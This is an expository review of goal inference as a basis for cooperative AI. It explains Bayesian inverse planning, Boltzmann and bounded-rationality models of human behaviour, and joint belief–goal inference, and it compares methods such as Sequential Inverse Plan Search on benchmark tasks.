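# Inferring Other Agents' Goals as a Basis for Cooperative AI

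## What it means to infer another agent's goals

Goal inference is the task of working out what a person, animal or machine is trying to bring about from what it does and says. People do it constantly when they work together. Suppose someone setting a dinner table lays out three plates and then asks a helper for "the forks and knives". The request includes no number, but most helpers would bring three of each, because the plates suggest that the person wants to set the table for three. If no plates were out yet, a sensible helper would ask how many to bring.

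The example comes from Tan Zhi-Xuan's *Research Statement*, which proposes a way to build machines that help like this. The machine treats people as approximately rational, meaning that they tend to choose actions and words that serve their goals, but they make mistakes and plan only so far ahead. From what a person says and does, the machine works out how probable each possible goal is. It then uses those probabilities to decide how to help, without waiting until one goal is certain. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) built a system called CLIPS that uses this approach to solve the plates problem.

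### The basic concepts

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions that change its surroundings, such as a cook, a driver or a robot. Its *goal* is what it is trying to bring about. The simplest way to write down a goal is as a target state of the world, such as a table set for three. A *reward function*, which scores states or actions by how much the agent values them, can hold more detail. For example, it can also record that the person setting the table prefers the everyday forks and dislikes walking to the kitchen twice. Many researchers use costs instead, which are rewards with the sign reversed.

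*Planning* means working out which actions will reach the goal without using too much time, effort or other resources. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) illustrates this with golf. The state of the game consists of the current hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball, and an action is a choice of club and type of shot. Nobody knows exactly where a difficult shot will land, so a golfer who plans well picks the shots that keep the expected number of strokes low. Planning produces a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The rule uses probabilities because even a good golfer sometimes takes the wrong club.

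Goal inference runs this process backwards, usually with *Bayes' rule*. In the dinner example, with invented figures, suppose the helper starts out thinking a table for two, three or four equally likely. A host laying for two would have exactly three plates out 5% of the time, a host laying for three 90% of the time, and a host laying for four, who might have stopped one plate short, 25% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's starting probability by how likely the observation would be under that goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The resulting probabilities, called the *posterior*, are about 4% for two, 75% for three and 21% for four. If there had been no plates, the request would have fitted all three dinners equally well, and the helper would have stayed at one third each.

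The 5% in this example matters because it allows for mistakes. A helper who assumed perfect planning would have used zero instead, and multiplying zero by later probabilities always gives zero. If the host was in fact laying for two and had miscounted, no later evidence could have corrected the helper. This is why the proposal refers to *approximately* rational agents.

### Where the idea came from

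The human ability to infer others' goals is part of what the psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978) named *theory of mind*. By their definition, an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because attributing them allows predictions about behaviour.

Premack and Woodruff showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, short videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas. They froze the last five seconds and offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution such as stepping onto a box. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors came on one problem, in which the actor had to lift cement blocks out of a box before moving it. Premack and Woodruff thought that she had understood what the actor wanted, but conceded that this experiment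 could not rule out other explanations. She might have been completing a familiar sequence of events, or picking what she would have done herself in the actor's place. Two decades later, Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, judged that research on apes had made no substantial progress on the question. In general, correct predictions alone do not show that an observer has inferred an agent's goal, because the observer could have reached them in another way.

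The philosopher Daniel Dennett treated ascribing goals as a way to predict behaviour. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) considers how a person might anticipate a chess computer's moves. One could trace its physical workings or follow its program, but the best chess computers were already too complex for either method to be practical. A human opponent does better to assume that the computer is trying to win and will find the best move. Dennett called this the *intentional stance*. Taking this stance does not require believing that the computer really has beliefs or desires, only that ascribing them makes its behaviour predictable, so the same method applies to people and machines. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes the procedure. The observer decides to treat something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will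 act accordingly. The observer starts by assuming full rationality and lowers that estimate when the agent's behaviour calls for it.

That procedure predicts behavior from goals. The 1971 paper also describes how people reason backward from behavior when a prediction fails. They first suppose that the other party lacked some information or cared about something different, and only then begin to doubt that party's rationality. This habit is reasonable, but it can lead an observer to mistake a blunder for an unusual desire.

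Computer scientists reached the reverse problem through their work on planning. Mirsky, Keren and Geib (2026), in *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)*, trace the field of *plan recognition* to a 1978 paper by Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson, who wanted a program to take in a sequence of actions, infer the goal behind them and arrange them into a plan of goals and subgoals. Kautz (1991) described the task as the inverse of constructing a plan. In 1986 Kautz and James Allen had worked out a method for cooking. It used a library of known plans, in which making a pasta dish consists of making noodles, boiling them and making a sauce. The method looked for the smallest set of goals that would account for the observed steps. It did not use probabilities, so it could not tell which of two explanations was more likely when both involved the same number of goals. During the 1990s other researchers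 brought in Bayesian methods to understand stories, follow traffic and guess what users of office software needed. Plan libraries have another drawback, even with probabilities, because somebody has to write the plans down beforehand.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* came from machine learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, under a reward function that its designers supply. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the reverse problem of finding the reward function from an agent's optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell wanted to teach machines skills by example and to find out what natural systems optimise. However, many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, and a function that scores everything at zero fits any behaviour. This ambiguity remains a problem for the field.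 Ng and Russell dealt with it by preferring a function that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from its alternatives. This gives a definite answer, but the preference is a convention and adds no evidence about what the agent values.

The MIT cognitive scientists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum connected these strands to the psychology. They first sketched their account in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, then developed it more fully in 2009, when they tested it against people's judgements of figures moving through mazes. They called it *inverse planning*, which means inferring an agent's goals, and sometimes its beliefs, by working out which of them would have led it to plan the observed actions. Because a planning procedure generates the expected behaviour for any goal in any layout, nobody needs to compile a library. Inverse planning also suits a single short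 episode, whereas researchers mostly apply inverse reinforcement learning to stored collections of expert demonstrations, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out.

Baker and colleagues open with the example of a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs back the way she came. She may be moving erratically towards the place she was always heading for, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and be hurrying to the next one. These explanations fit the same movements but assume different kinds of goal. An observer who considers only one fixed destination has to treat the turn as noise. Inverse planning therefore needs a good deal of prior knowledge about what agents might want, and this has to come from a source other than the observed behaviour.

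Later work has widened the range of things to infer. Zhi-Xuan's 2025 MIT doctoral thesis, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, applies the method to goals, the intentions behind ambiguous instructions, and the social norms that a group of agents seems to follow.

### Cooperative AI, and why understanding is part of it

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a field called *cooperative AI*, which they defined as AI research that tries to help individuals, both humans and machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They proposed it partly because AI researchers had favoured problems such as chess, Go and two-player poker, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and the players have no reason to cooperate. They found that when machine learning and reinforcement learning papers cited multi-agent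 work, about 10 to 15% of those citations were to work on such pure conflicts, compared with 2% for economics papers.

They list four capabilities that cooperation draws on: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and institutions such as norms and laws. They use a small game to show the value of understanding. Two researchers, Row and Column, each choose to work on problem C or problem D. Row is happy with either problem as long as the two work together. Column prefers C whatever Row does. In each cell below, Row's payoff comes first.

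| | Column works on C | Column works on D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row works on C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **Row works on D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

If Row knows what Column wants, Row can predict that Column will work on C and should do the same, which gives both their best result. If Row does not know, these payoffs make C worth choosing only if Row thinks Column is at least 52% likely to choose it. If Row puts the chance at one half, Row works on D while Column works on C, and both do worse. Their interests do not conflict in this game, and the loss comes entirely from Row's ignorance of Column's preferences.

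Dafoe and colleagues use "understanding" broadly enough to include behaviour that has adapted to what others do, through evolution or trial-and-error learning, without an explicit model of anyone's mind. Inferring goals is therefore one route to understanding among several. They argue for it on the grounds that learning another agent's whole strategy from behaviour alone is generally implausible. A strategy specifies a response to every situation that might arise, most of which the observer will never see, and the agent may have reasons to misrepresent it. Preferences and beliefs cause behaviour, so an observer who knows them can predict actions in new situations. This argument holds only to the extent that the agent acts on its preferences in a regular way.

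Knowing another agent's preferences is not always enough for cooperation. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best if both go after a stag, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets the worst outcome. Even if each knows what the other wants, both may settle for a hare because each fears the other will, so they need to talk.

### Three tasks

What an agent should do with an inferred goal depends on how its interests relate to the other agent's. Three situations recur in the research, and each requires quite different behavior from the agent.

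When someone helps a host with a dinner, the host knows what the dinner requires, and the helper wants whatever the host wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced the standard formal model of this situation, now usually called an *assistance game*. In this model, a person and a machine both receive reward according to the person's reward function, which the machine does not know at the start. Because their interests do not conflict, the machine's main difficulty is a lack of information, and a good posterior over reward functions gives it most of what it needs to choose a good action.

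Agents that share a goal still have to coordinate their actions. Two people setting a table together may agree on the result, yet both go to get the cutlery, leaving nobody to get the glasses. Each has to predict a partner who is also predicting them. Zhi-Xuan has in mind teams of people and robots working on construction sites and in rescues. An agent's *order* of theory of mind is the number of levels of "she thinks that I think" it reasons through. Premack and Woodruff supposed that people become uncomfortable after about four levels, while Dafoe and colleagues cite later evidence that they can manage at least seven. Reasoning through even four levels at every move would take a machine a lot of computation.

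**Cooperating when interests differ.** In a *mixed-motive setting*, the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Dafoe and colleagues describe a driver in heavy traffic who wants to cross several lanes. A second driver would make room, but only if the first promises to keep moving and not stay in the lane. Even if the second driver infers the first one's goal perfectly, they may still have grounds to refuse. An agent that knows another's goals can work out which bargains both might accept, but not whether the other will keep its side. An agent that expects others to infer its goals may also disguise them, because anyone who knows what it values most knows what to threaten.

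Dafoe and colleagues call the relation between a person and a machine assistant a "vertical" coordination problem, because one party's wishes have priority. They see "horizontal" problems, which involve several parties whose preferences all count, as the core of cooperative AI. A well-aligned assistant and its user are an edge case because their interests coincide completely. Yet much of the work on inferring goals, including the plates example, addresses vertical problems. Researchers developed these methods with people who were willing to be understood, or who at least had no reason to hide what they wanted, whereas a driver competing for a gap in traffic may have such a reason.

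## Modelling an agent that is only approximately rational

To infer a goal from someone's actions, an observer needs a model of how goals lead to actions. The simplest model is that people always take the best route to what they want. Suppose a person is standing in a corridor with a tea urn four steps to the left and a coffee machine four steps to the right. A step toward either one leaves three steps to it and five to the other, so a perfect planner who wants tea never steps right. If a real person who wants tea steps right while looking at a phone, an observer who assumes perfect planning rules out tea for good. If the person then turns back, the observer rules out coffee too and has no goal left that explains the person's steps.

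The assumption of rationality is still attractive because it can be applied in any setting. Ho and Griffiths (2021) explain in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* that an engineer who knows what a rational agent values can derive what it will do somewhere new. But people are not rational in this sense, and since the 1970s psychologists have compiled a long list of human departures from rationality. The list describes particular situations accurately, but it is hard to know which item will apply in a new one. Researchers on goal inference have mostly kept the rational planner and added some noise.

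### The Boltzmann rule

The usual way to add noise is *Boltzmann rationality*, the assumption that better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(action | state, goal) = exp(−β × C(action)) / Σ exp(−β × C(each available action))

C is the cost of reaching the goal after taking the action, which in the corridor is the number of steps still to go. The bottom line adds up the same quantity for every available action, so that the probabilities sum to one. For a tea drinker with β = 1, a step left gets a weight of exp(−3), or about 0.050, and a step right gets exp(−5), or about 0.007. The probability of stepping left is therefore 0.050 / 0.057, or about 0.88. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the cheaper action:

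| β | P(left), wants tea | P(left), wants coffee |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

When β is near 0 the person ignores costs and acts at random, and when it is large the person almost never makes a mistake. A negative β describes someone who tends to choose the worse action. A tea drinker with β = −1 behaves exactly like a coffee drinker with β = 1, so an observer who allows both signs cannot tell the two apart. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses the rule in this cost form and requires β to be positive.

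The value of β means little without the units of cost. If each step takes two seconds, β = 0.5 with cost measured in seconds gives the same predictions as β = 1 with cost measured in steps. A β fitted to one task therefore does not automatically apply to another.

People also seem to allow for other people's mistakes. Ying and colleagues recruited 222 players for a treasure hunt in which they could pay a small price to watch a better-informed agent. Their model's predictions of how long players would watch correlated closely with the actual times (r = 0.83). Players watched slightly longer than predicted, perhaps to make sure the agent's last step had not been a mistake.

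### Near-duplicate actions

The Boltzmann rule grew out of work on choices between a few distinct options. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces it to the psychologist Duncan Luce, whose choice axiom implies that people pick each option with a probability proportional to its desirability. Movements are rarely so distinct. If a robot's list of possible actions includes three slightly different ways of stepping right, the rule with β = 1 gives a tea drinker only a 0.71 probability of stepping left, down from 0.88, although nothing about the person or the corridor has changed.

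Bobu and colleagues tested how adding similar options affects people's choices, using 80 people online who chose paths around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. A separate group of 37 saw two more paths on the right, both very similar to the first. The Boltzmann rule predicted that only 23% would go left, but 41% did. Bobu and colleagues' alternative, LESS, reduces the weight of a path that has many similar neighbours, and it predicted 47.5%. The result differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction, though a group of 37 is too small to show that the extra paths had no effect. LESS also requires someone to decide which features of a path matter when measuring similarity.

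### Mistakes that repeat

The Boltzmann rule treats a person's mistakes as independent of each other, so once the observer knows the goal and the current state, the person's earlier actions do not help to predict the next one. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, and the Boltzmann rule predicts it for the fifth day even though the person has taken route A four days in a row.

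This matters for inferring goals as well as for predicting actions. A tea drinker might start to the right every morning to glance at a noticeboard. Under the rule with β = 1, the chance of three such detours in three mornings is about 1 in 600, so an observer who relies on the rule will become almost certain that the person wants coffee. But if the detour is a habit, the second and third mornings add very little information to the first.

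Laidlaw and Dragan assume instead that a person chooses a whole policy and keeps to it. Policies that earn more reward are exponentially more likely, as in the Boltzmann rule, but here each observed action is evidence about later ones. The observer starts with this distribution over policies and updates it while watching. If the reward function is known, the method needs no earlier recordings of people.

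There are far too many policies to list, so one approach is to train a neural network that takes the current state and a string of random numbers and gives the probability of each action. Each string stands for a different policy. The training favours policies that score well but differ from one another. To predict a person's next move, the program can estimate which strings fit that person's moves so far. Alternatively, a second network, trained on thousands of simulated games, can predict the move directly.

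They tested the method on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens tested, the Boltzmann model predicted the players' moves no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as one trained to imitate other human players, and it adapted to each player within a game of less than three minutes.

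Laidlaw and Dragan also used their model to train artificial cooking partners, which did better than partners trained with the Boltzmann model when tested with a program trained on human play. Partners that could remember the other player's earlier moves did about as well as partners that could not. The model may therefore have helped by preparing partners for a wider range of behaviour rather than by letting them adapt to an individual, although Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that partners with memory were harder to train. They also expect a model that predicts people better to be better for inferring their rewards, but they did not test this, since the players' goal was known throughout.

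### Limited planning

The cost C in the Boltzmann rule is the true cost of the best route after each action. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a person who followed the rule exactly would have to know all these costs. Such a person would still sometimes choose badly, whereas real people often make mistakes because they have not worked out the consequences.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one. The agent goes to the orange star when the route is easy to find, but settles for the blue star when the route is hard to find, even if both routes to the orange star are the same length. The Boltzmann rule predicts the same behaviour in both cases because the lengths are the same, so explaining the change requires a model of the agent's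 search.

One model assumes that the agent searches for a good action and stops after a certain amount of work, its *inference budget*. The observer fits the reward function together with a probability distribution over budgets for each agent or group of agents. This is practical when the search can stop at any point and still give an answer. A search to depth 20 passes through all the shallower depths, so testing every budget takes about as long as testing the largest.

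Jacob and colleagues tried the model on three tasks. In the maze task, they simulated agents with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. The language task used 46,994 rounds of a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener has to pick it out. Here the budget is the number of rounds of reasoning the players do about each other, which is close to their order of theory of mind. In the chess task, the budget is the number of positions a player explores before moving.

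| Task | What the model predicts | Budget model | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, simulated agents | Next move | 44% | 20% (Boltzmann) |
| Colours, people grouped by skill | Colour the speaker meant | 84.0% | 83.9% (Boltzmann) |
| Colours, rounds grouped by difficulty | Colour the speaker meant | 82.7% | 83.5% (Boltzmann) |
| Chess, people grouped by rating | Next move | 44.17% | 43.77% (fixed amount of search) |

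The large gain came from the maze, where the agents planned the way the model assumed. With human data the gains were tiny, and in one comparison the budget model did worse. More interestingly, chess players' fitted budgets rose with their own rating, their opponent's rating and the time available. In the colour game, the weakest speakers just named the colour, while stronger ones sometimes considered how the listener would interpret the word. An assistant could use this information, for example by giving a hint at the start of a maze to an agent with a small budget.

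More recent work has found larger gains with people. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) assume that a person has one reward function but looks further ahead in some situations than in others. They fit the reward function, a separate policy for each planning depth, and the probability of each depth in each situation. In one task 52 people steered a pedestrian across a road, and in the other 47 people overtook cars on a motorway. On episodes kept out of the training data, the method correctly predicted 64.7% of actions for the pedestrian and 71.8% for the cars, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes unlimited foresight. However, they inferred a reward function consistent with the standard method's, so the better predictions did not come with a clearly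 different picture of what people wanted.

Shallow planning also fits how people think about unfamiliar games. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), a simulated player that looked one move ahead was a better match for people's predictions of game outcomes than players that looked about three or five moves ahead. The agents in Sequential Inverse Plan Search, a method for inferring goals, likewise plan only part of the way before they act, then plan again.

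Sometimes a person's behaviour gives no evidence of how far ahead they plan. Someone who looks four steps ahead and someone who looks forty steps ahead will act alike in a corridor where two drinks are each four steps away. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, using simulated agents that incurred a penalty to uncover rewards in a branching tree before choosing a path through it. How well the researchers could infer an agent's planning depth and memory depended on the shape of the tree, and no single tree was best by every measure.

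### False beliefs and biases

A person may also plan carefully and still act against their own interests, because of a false belief or a consistent bias. One simple response is to treat such behaviour as weaker evidence of their goals. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the fixed β with one that changes with the situation. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies a similar idea to training language models, where a program infers a reward function from people's choices between pairs of answers. It proposes a lower β where biases are likely to distort those choices, so that they count for less. This reduces the effect of a bias without correcting it. If people consistently prefer confident answers to accurate ones, their choices still count as evidence that confident answers are better, though as weaker evidence.

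A more ambitious approach is to model the bias itself. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

Their model allows for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards. In its simplest form, a reward that is d days away is worth only 1/(1 + d) of its value today. Someone who discounts like this takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. In their main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it. A model that allows only for random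 errors has to treat Beth's detour as a mistake.

Their program uses a person's movements to infer their preferences, their beliefs, how strongly they discount the future, how much random noise affects their choices, and whether they foresee temptation. They tested it on a fictional person who went to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once, taking the longer route to the café. The program gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, while a version without discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 human judges, 54% chose the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, which is too close to an even split to be strong support. Because the person was fictional, agreement with the judges shows only that the program's inferences somewhat resemble people's, not that either was right.

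Inverse reinforcement learning could in principle explain a biased person's behaviour by attributing an unusual reward to them. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, tested this with a simulated driver who tended not to notice ice. They gave the standard method the true rewards for reaching the destination and avoiding obstacles, and let it fit β, a rate of random actions, a discount rate and a bonus for driving on ice. The resulting driver was more erratic than the original and sometimes failed to arrive. It also largely avoided one of two ice patches that the original had crossed about equally often. Banerjee and colleagues chose this scenario to show that such failures can happen, so the result does not show how common they are.

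Their own model assumes that drivers plan well but consider only some of the objects around them, and it estimates how strongly a driver tends to notice or ignore each kind of object. With simulated drivers, it estimated a tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that the modelled drivers usually paid attention to parked cars whatever their bias, so their behaviour showed little sign of that bias.

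Forgetting can make sensible behaviour look erratic. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models an agent that sees an object and must remember it while walking to the matching end of a T-shaped maze. The agent may forget the object at every step, but otherwise plans well. An agent with a poor memory sometimes turns back to check the object again, which an observer using the Boltzmann rule would treat as noise. The paper's method estimates the rate of forgetting from the agent's movements, and its average error fell by 90% within 45 steps.

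They then trained an assistant to use these estimates. It rarely interrupted users with good memories, gave more reminders and suggestions to moderately forgetful ones, and mainly told the most forgetful which way to go. The users were all simulated, and the kind of forgetting to look for was built into the method. An assistant working with real people would first have to find out whether someone who turns back has forgotten something, changed their mind or just taken a wrong step.

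## Working back from actions to goals

The dinner example used Bayes' rule on a single observation, the three plates. For a series of observed actions, the rule is:

P(goal | actions) = P(goal) × P(action 1 | state 1, goal) × P(action 2 | state 2, goal) × … ÷ Z

Z is the sum of the same product over all candidate goals, and P(goal) is the goal's starting probability, or *prior*. Each of the other factors is a *likelihood*, the probability of an action if the person had that goal. The Boltzmann rule gives each likelihood.

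### The corridor again

The person is midway between the tea urn on the left and the coffee machine on the right. The observer initially thinks both drinks are equally likely. The observer also assumes β = 1, which gives a step to the left a probability of 0.88 if the person wants tea and 0.12 if the person wants coffee. After one step to the left, the posterior probability of tea is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88. After a second, it is 0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²), or 0.98.

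If the person then steps back to the right, the posterior for tea returns to 0.88. The third step exactly cancels the second because, anywhere between the two drinks, moving towards a drink leaves a route two steps shorter than moving away from it. The table shows the posterior for tea under three sets of assumptions.

| Steps seen so far | β = 1, equal priors | β = 0.5, equal priors | β = 1, one person in ten wants tea |
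|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Left | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Left, left | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Left, left, right | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.45 |

With β = 0.5, the observer needs two steps to reach the 0.88 probability that one step gave before. Each step to the left multiplies the odds of tea by exp(2β). An observer who assumes β = 1 for a person whose true value is 0.5 will therefore count each step as two.

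This calculation depends only on the number of steps left minus the number of steps right. Someone who has taken six steps left and five steps right leaves the observer with the same 0.88 as someone who has taken one step left. A person watching would probably conclude that the first walker was pacing or could not decide, but neither possibility is on the list of goals.

### Inferring beliefs at the same time

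The person in the corridor knew where both drinks were. People often act without such knowledge, and then their actions depend on what they believe as well as on what they want. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, who walks to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may want a book and wrongly think the library is open. Or he may expect it to be closed but need the book so badly that he tries anyway. If he arrives carrying a book due back tomorrow, he may only be looking for the drop box.

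The observer can deal with this by giving a probability to each combination of a goal and a belief. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, write the rule for a single action roughly as follows, where ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to one:

P(goal, beliefs, percept, world | action) ∝ P(goal, first belief, world) × P(percept | world) × P(new belief | percept, first belief) × P(action | new belief, goal)

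The percept is what the agent sees from where it stands. The model assumes that the agent updates its beliefs sensibly after each percept, then uses the Boltzmann rule to pick an action based on those beliefs, even if they are false.

Their main example is a student looking for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but it has only two spots for them to park. The student sees the Korean truck in the near spot, walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. The most plausible explanation is that the student wanted Mexican food, which is not on campus that day. A method that treats only the places a person walks to as possible goals cannot infer this.

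Some invented figures show how the calculation gets there. Suppose that the student has one favourite truck and expects one particular thing in the far spot, and that all nine combinations start out equally likely. A student who expects the favourite truck behind the building walks past the Korean truck 90% of the time, and any other student does so 10% of the time. On finding the Lebanese truck, a student who likes it best turns back 10% of the time and one who likes the Korean truck best turns back 90% of the time. A student who likes the Mexican truck best turns back half the time, since either of the trucks on campus might be the second choice. Multiplying and rescaling gives these posteriors:

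| Favourite truck | Expected Lebanese | Expected Mexican | Expected nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 10% | 10% | 10% | 29% |
| Lebanese | 10% | 1% | 1% | 12% |
| Mexican | 5% | 48% | 5% | 59% |

The observer's inferences about the student's goals and beliefs depend on each other. If the observer learned that the student had expected an empty spot, the Mexican truck's chances of being the favourite would drop to one in three and the Korean truck's would rise to 60%, because a student who walked on with no hope of finding a better truck was probably just wandering.

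The observer can use the same calculation to learn about the world. Suppose the observer cannot see the far spot either, and the student goes around the building and does not come back. Then there is probably a truck there, and the student probably likes it better than the Korean one.

Adding beliefs makes the list of hypotheses much longer. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) applies joint inference to a maze in which an agent looks for keys inside boxes to unlock doors and reach one of four gems. It keeps the list finite by representing each belief as a fixed number of equal units of probability shared among the boxes. If a key is in one of three boxes and there are three units, the agent can have ten different beliefs. With four gems and three possible true locations, the observer has 120 combinations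 and can check them all. With ten boxes and ten units, there would be 92,378 beliefs for each combination of a gem and a location.

Ying and colleagues also simplify the planning. To estimate the cost of an action for an agent that is unsure where the key is, they calculate the cost for each possible location and average the results, weighted by the agent's beliefs. This in effect assumes that the agent's uncertainty will disappear after its next move. The method works tolerably when the same action both informs the agent and advances its goal, such as opening a box to get a key. It would not explain why someone would make a detour purely to gather information.

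*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) reduces the computation by assuming that the agent knows everything about its surroundings, even though the observer does not. The observer then has to consider only combinations of a goal and a state of the world. If the agent walks straight to the third box, the observer can infer that the key is there. However, an agent that opens two empty boxes before finding the key, because it had a false belief about where the key was, just looks inefficient.

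### The cost of planning for every goal

In the corridor, the observer could measure the effort each route takes by counting steps. In most settings, the observer has to compute this effort by planning, and has to do so for every candidate goal, including those the person is not pursuing. The food-truck program of 2011 allowed seven strengths of desire for each of three trucks, or 343 possible reward functions, and Baker and colleagues had to solve a separate planning problem for each one.

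A common way to do this is *value iteration*, which starts with rough values for all the states and keeps recalculating each from its neighbours until the values settle. The observer can then look up the likelihood of any action in any state. However, the number of states grows very quickly with the number of objects. A taxi on a small grid with one passenger has 125 states. A simulated computer network in which an attacker can do several things to each of ten servers has about 10³⁰, too many for any program to go through one by one.

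### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

People cannot plan through 10³⁰ states either. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses this limit to reduce the observer's computation. Its method, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), assumes that the agent makes a short plan, follows it, and plans again when it runs out. The observer then needs to simulate only these short plans, and only up to the point the agent has reached.

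The modelled agent first draws a random budget, the number of states it will examine before it stops searching. The budget averages 38 states in the main experiments. The agent then searches outwards from its current state, favouring states that seem to lie on the shortest routes, counting both the distance so far and a quick estimate of the distance still to go. When the budget runs out, it follows the route to the last state it picked. It searches again, with a new budget, only when it reaches the end of that route or something unexpected happens.

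A Boltzmann agent knows the best route but may deviate from it at any step. In this model, the randomness is in the planning instead, so the agent follows its plan faithfully, but the plan may be poor. Its mistakes are therefore sequences of actions that follow a poor plan, such as walking all the way to a door without the key that opens it.

The observer keeps a set of weighted hypotheses, which statisticians call *particles*. Each consists of a goal and a plan that an agent with that goal might have made. In the main experiments there were ten per goal, all with the same weight at the start. Every time the agent does something, the program updates the set:

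1. It extends each hypothesis by one step. If the imagined plan already covers this moment, the program just reads off the next action. Otherwise it runs the short search to make more plan.
2. It reweights each hypothesis according to how well the predicted state matches the observed one. The program allows for some error in observation, but not much: a prediction that puts the agent one square from its true position loses about 3,000 times as much weight as a perfect match.
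3. If a few hypotheses now hold most of the weight, it resamples. It draws a new set at random in proportion to the weights, so that good hypotheses get copied and bad ones disappear.

At any point, the posterior probability of a goal is the share of the total weight of hypotheses with that goal. Since most plans already cover the next step, the program rarely has to do much planning at once.

Resampling can discard a goal that later turns out to be right. An optional fourth step, *rejuvenation*, is meant to correct this. It proposes a change to a hypothesis, either by swapping in a goal that the agent now seems close to or by replanning from around the moment when the imagined path diverged from the real one. A standard statistical test then determines whether the change is accepted.

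Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS on four tasks. In Taxi, the goal is where to take a passenger. In Doors, Keys & Gems, an agent uses keys to unlock doors on the way to one of three gems, and each key works only once. In Block Words, the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words, and in Intrusion Detection, it attacks servers. The team compared SIPS with a Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning that used value iteration and the Boltzmann rule. Because value iteration could not cover the larger tasks, they also ran a version that received all the agents' paths beforehand and concentrated on the states along them. That version could not be used to follow an agent live, but it makes a demanding comparison. The table gives the share of problems in which each method ranked the true goal first at the halfway point of the agent's path, and its average computing time per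 step.

| Task (goals) | SIPS | Inverse reinforcement learning | The same, given the paths beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3) | 56%, 2.6 s | 42%, 0.2 s | 44%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, Keys & Gems (3) | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 60%, 7 s |
| Block Words (5) | 84%, 4.2 s | 49%, 64 s | 80%, 2.1 s |
| Intrusion Detection (20) | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6 s |

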